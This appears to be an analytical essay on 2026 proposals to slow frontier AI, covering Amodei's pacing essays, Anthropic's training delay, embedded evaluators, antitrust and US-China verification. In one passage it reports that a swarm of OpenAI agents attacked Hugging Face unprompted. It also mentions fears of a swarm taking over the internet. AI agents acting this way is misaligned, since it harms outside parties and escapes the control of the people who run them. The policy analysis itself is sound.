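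The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines, and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI. By signing, the people who set the pace at these companies said that competition kept them from slowing down alone. Nobody from SpaceX or a Chinese lab is among the first twenty names on the list.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that labs must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

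Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
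3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours. Agreeing required little of them, because the steps that would slow anyone down needed governments to act first.

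The American government's first response was mild. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

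On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier AI and described what Anthropic was already doing. The two are easy to confuse:

| | What Anthropic does | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | METR staff have employee-like access | The same at every frontier lab |
| Wait before a new model can help improve its successors | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, which a regulator could extend |
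| Holding models back | Put off one model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks | Government power to block training or release if the public risk is unacceptable |

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. This may matter more for slow safety research than the delay does, because the reassigned staff could still be doing that work in five years, while the delay might end in January.

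OpenAI announced in November that it would let four outside organisations assess its work from inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

### What slowing down has cost

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October as telling investors that the company would take in evaluators on its own but would do the rest of this only if the whole industry did. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the filing also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed a training run.

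He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The model in the earlier example would add $17 billion a year to Anthropic's revenue, so releasing it six weeks late would postpone about $2 billion, or 3% of annual sales. The cost could be lower, because Anthropic can improve its methods while it waits and make up some of the time.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much each measure would slow dangerous progress:

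| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, in the group's model the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments during the delay, with help from the models they already have. A waiting period temporarily takes that help away with each new model. These are median forecasts from one group, with wide uncertainty, but it is plausible that the waiting period, Anthropic's less publicised promise, would slow the company more than the training delay.

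A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay set Anthropic back. The company might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, although evaluators inside the company might be able to. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That pause could cost Anthropic more than the delay, because a finished model earns little while most customers can't use it.

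Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Some buyers may have welcomed the caution, but 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, suggests that others bought because the shares had fallen below their IPO price the week before. Alphabet's shares rose 7.4% the same day, though it hadn't delayed any training. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, which may have made its models look more powerful.

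One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would treat a year's delay, but it fits the fourth view, that rivals limit a lab's caution more than its shareholders do.

OpenAI's known pause, which Altman described in the summer, came after its agents had already caused harm. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that safety problems delayed OpenAI by about as long again in the autumn, but gives no source. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has less choice than it appears to.

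### Why Anthropic won't stop alone

Amodei could take Anthropic out of the race if he thinks the pace is dangerous. He rejects this because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks a lab can build it safely. He also believes in what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread to the others.

Amodei describes one way this happens. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into both the race on safety and the race on capabilities, and that even the best current safety practices are far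 from adequate.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses hypothetical probabilities to argue for staying in the race. If the chance that things go well is 80% when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly and 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. But the second estimate should account for how rivals would behave after Anthropic left. They might feel less pressure and take more care, and the figure might then be 70%. Anthropic's leaders would prefer to leave only if it exceeded 80%, and they have obvious reasons to trust themselves more than outsiders would.

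The same numbers give them a reason to want a joint slowdown. If it raised everyone's chances to 90%, Anthropic could support it without deciding which lab is the most responsible.

### Antitrust law and suspicious timing

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Two labs that agreed to delay their next models could be breaking it, even if they did so for public safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected this defence.

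Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law would mostly solve the antitrust problem, because each lab would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with its rivals. Companies can also lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. But the slowdown would then depend on Congress, and the race could be over before Congress acts.

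Critics also suspect the companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit them. Trent says talk of slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already there. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning say how the race should be run.

Part of the proposal fits this suspicion poorly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed the rules. A company hoping for a weak regulator would ask for the opposite. The 90-day waiting period would mainly restrict whoever has the most capable model, and it is nearly as long as the gap Raschka measured.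 Mandatory testing is a better example of a moat, since it may cost a small lab almost as much as a large one.

The timing of Amodei's September essay also bothered people. He published it two months before the IPO and a few days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about the danger. Karpf points out that the company was boasting at the time of a potential market worth $30 trillion. To a critic, the essay helped advertise the power of Anthropic's products.

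That explanation is weaker for the November essay, which came after the company had raised its money and which announced a delay as well as expressing a wish. But Anthropic may have to sell more shares, and OpenAI plans its own IPO for 2027, so critics will always be able to point to a share sale around the same time. It is more useful to ask whether the delay was real and what it achieved than why Amodei announced it.

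Other critics think Anthropic has done far too little. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its listing and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

### Whether an American slowdown is enough

The AI Futures Project welcomes most of Amodei's proposals but thinks he relies too much on what the United States can do alone. Lifland says making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If five years were needed, even a one-year lead would cover only a fifth of that time.

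His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume the work, as slowly as it could without losing.

The disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe. If Amodei is right that another year or two would help greatly, American labs could get much of that time by slowing down on their own. But if making superintelligence safe takes ten years of research, rivals would overtake them with most of the work still to do. Every long-term research bet faces this difficulty in a race.

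Chinese leaders have reasons to distrust either plan. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on selling China advanced chips, and both he and Mowshowitz support three bills in Congress meant to restrain China. Chinese leaders could see an offer to slow down that comes with chip controls as a plan to make the American lead permanent. China would also give up more than the United States by agreeing to slow down, because it is behind.

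Rivals can make a limited deal without trusting each other. The two governments have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The United States could also offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspections. But extra chips would help China catch up if the deal later collapsed, so American officials would have to be confident in the inspectors.

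### What a deal would have to verify

A binding deal would have to define what labs are slowing down. Large pretraining runs are the easiest thing to check, because they would be hard to hide from an inspector inside the company, but the AI Futures Project estimates that delaying one such run achieves very little.

A waiting period would do more but would be harder to police. Inspectors would need records of who used the new model and why. They would also have to judge ambiguous cases. If an engineer used the model to make customers' requests run faster, for example, the same change might also speed up research, and inspectors would have to decide whether that broke the rule. If the lab had already released the model, inspectors would also have to watch its rivals, who could otherwise use it to improve their own models first.

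Lifland prefers a limit on how much compute labs may use for AI research. A regulator would have to count chips and check what they were running, but wouldn't have to decide whether a particular model was safe. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that such decisions are bound to be contested. He still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts the companies' judgement even less.

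Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to checking any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine both a lab's finished models and how it trains them. This could work within one country. Between countries, each side would have to let the other's inspectors, or neutral ones, into some of its most secret buildings. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they don't show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would also have to look for chips a government had hidden.

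Detection would also have to be quick. If two labs are three months apart, catching a secret project after six months is too late, because the lab that cheated may already be ahead. The penalty would have to take away what that lab had gained, for example by shutting down the chips it had used. A fine would not deter labs that expected the winner to earn trillions.

The choice of limit also matters for slow research. A lab with a fixed allowance of research compute might spend all of it on its surest ideas, leaving a ten-year project no better off. A waiting period would let the lab use its chips however it liked. Regulators could exempt safety research from a compute limit, but they would then have to judge which experiments qualified. That could be difficult, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.
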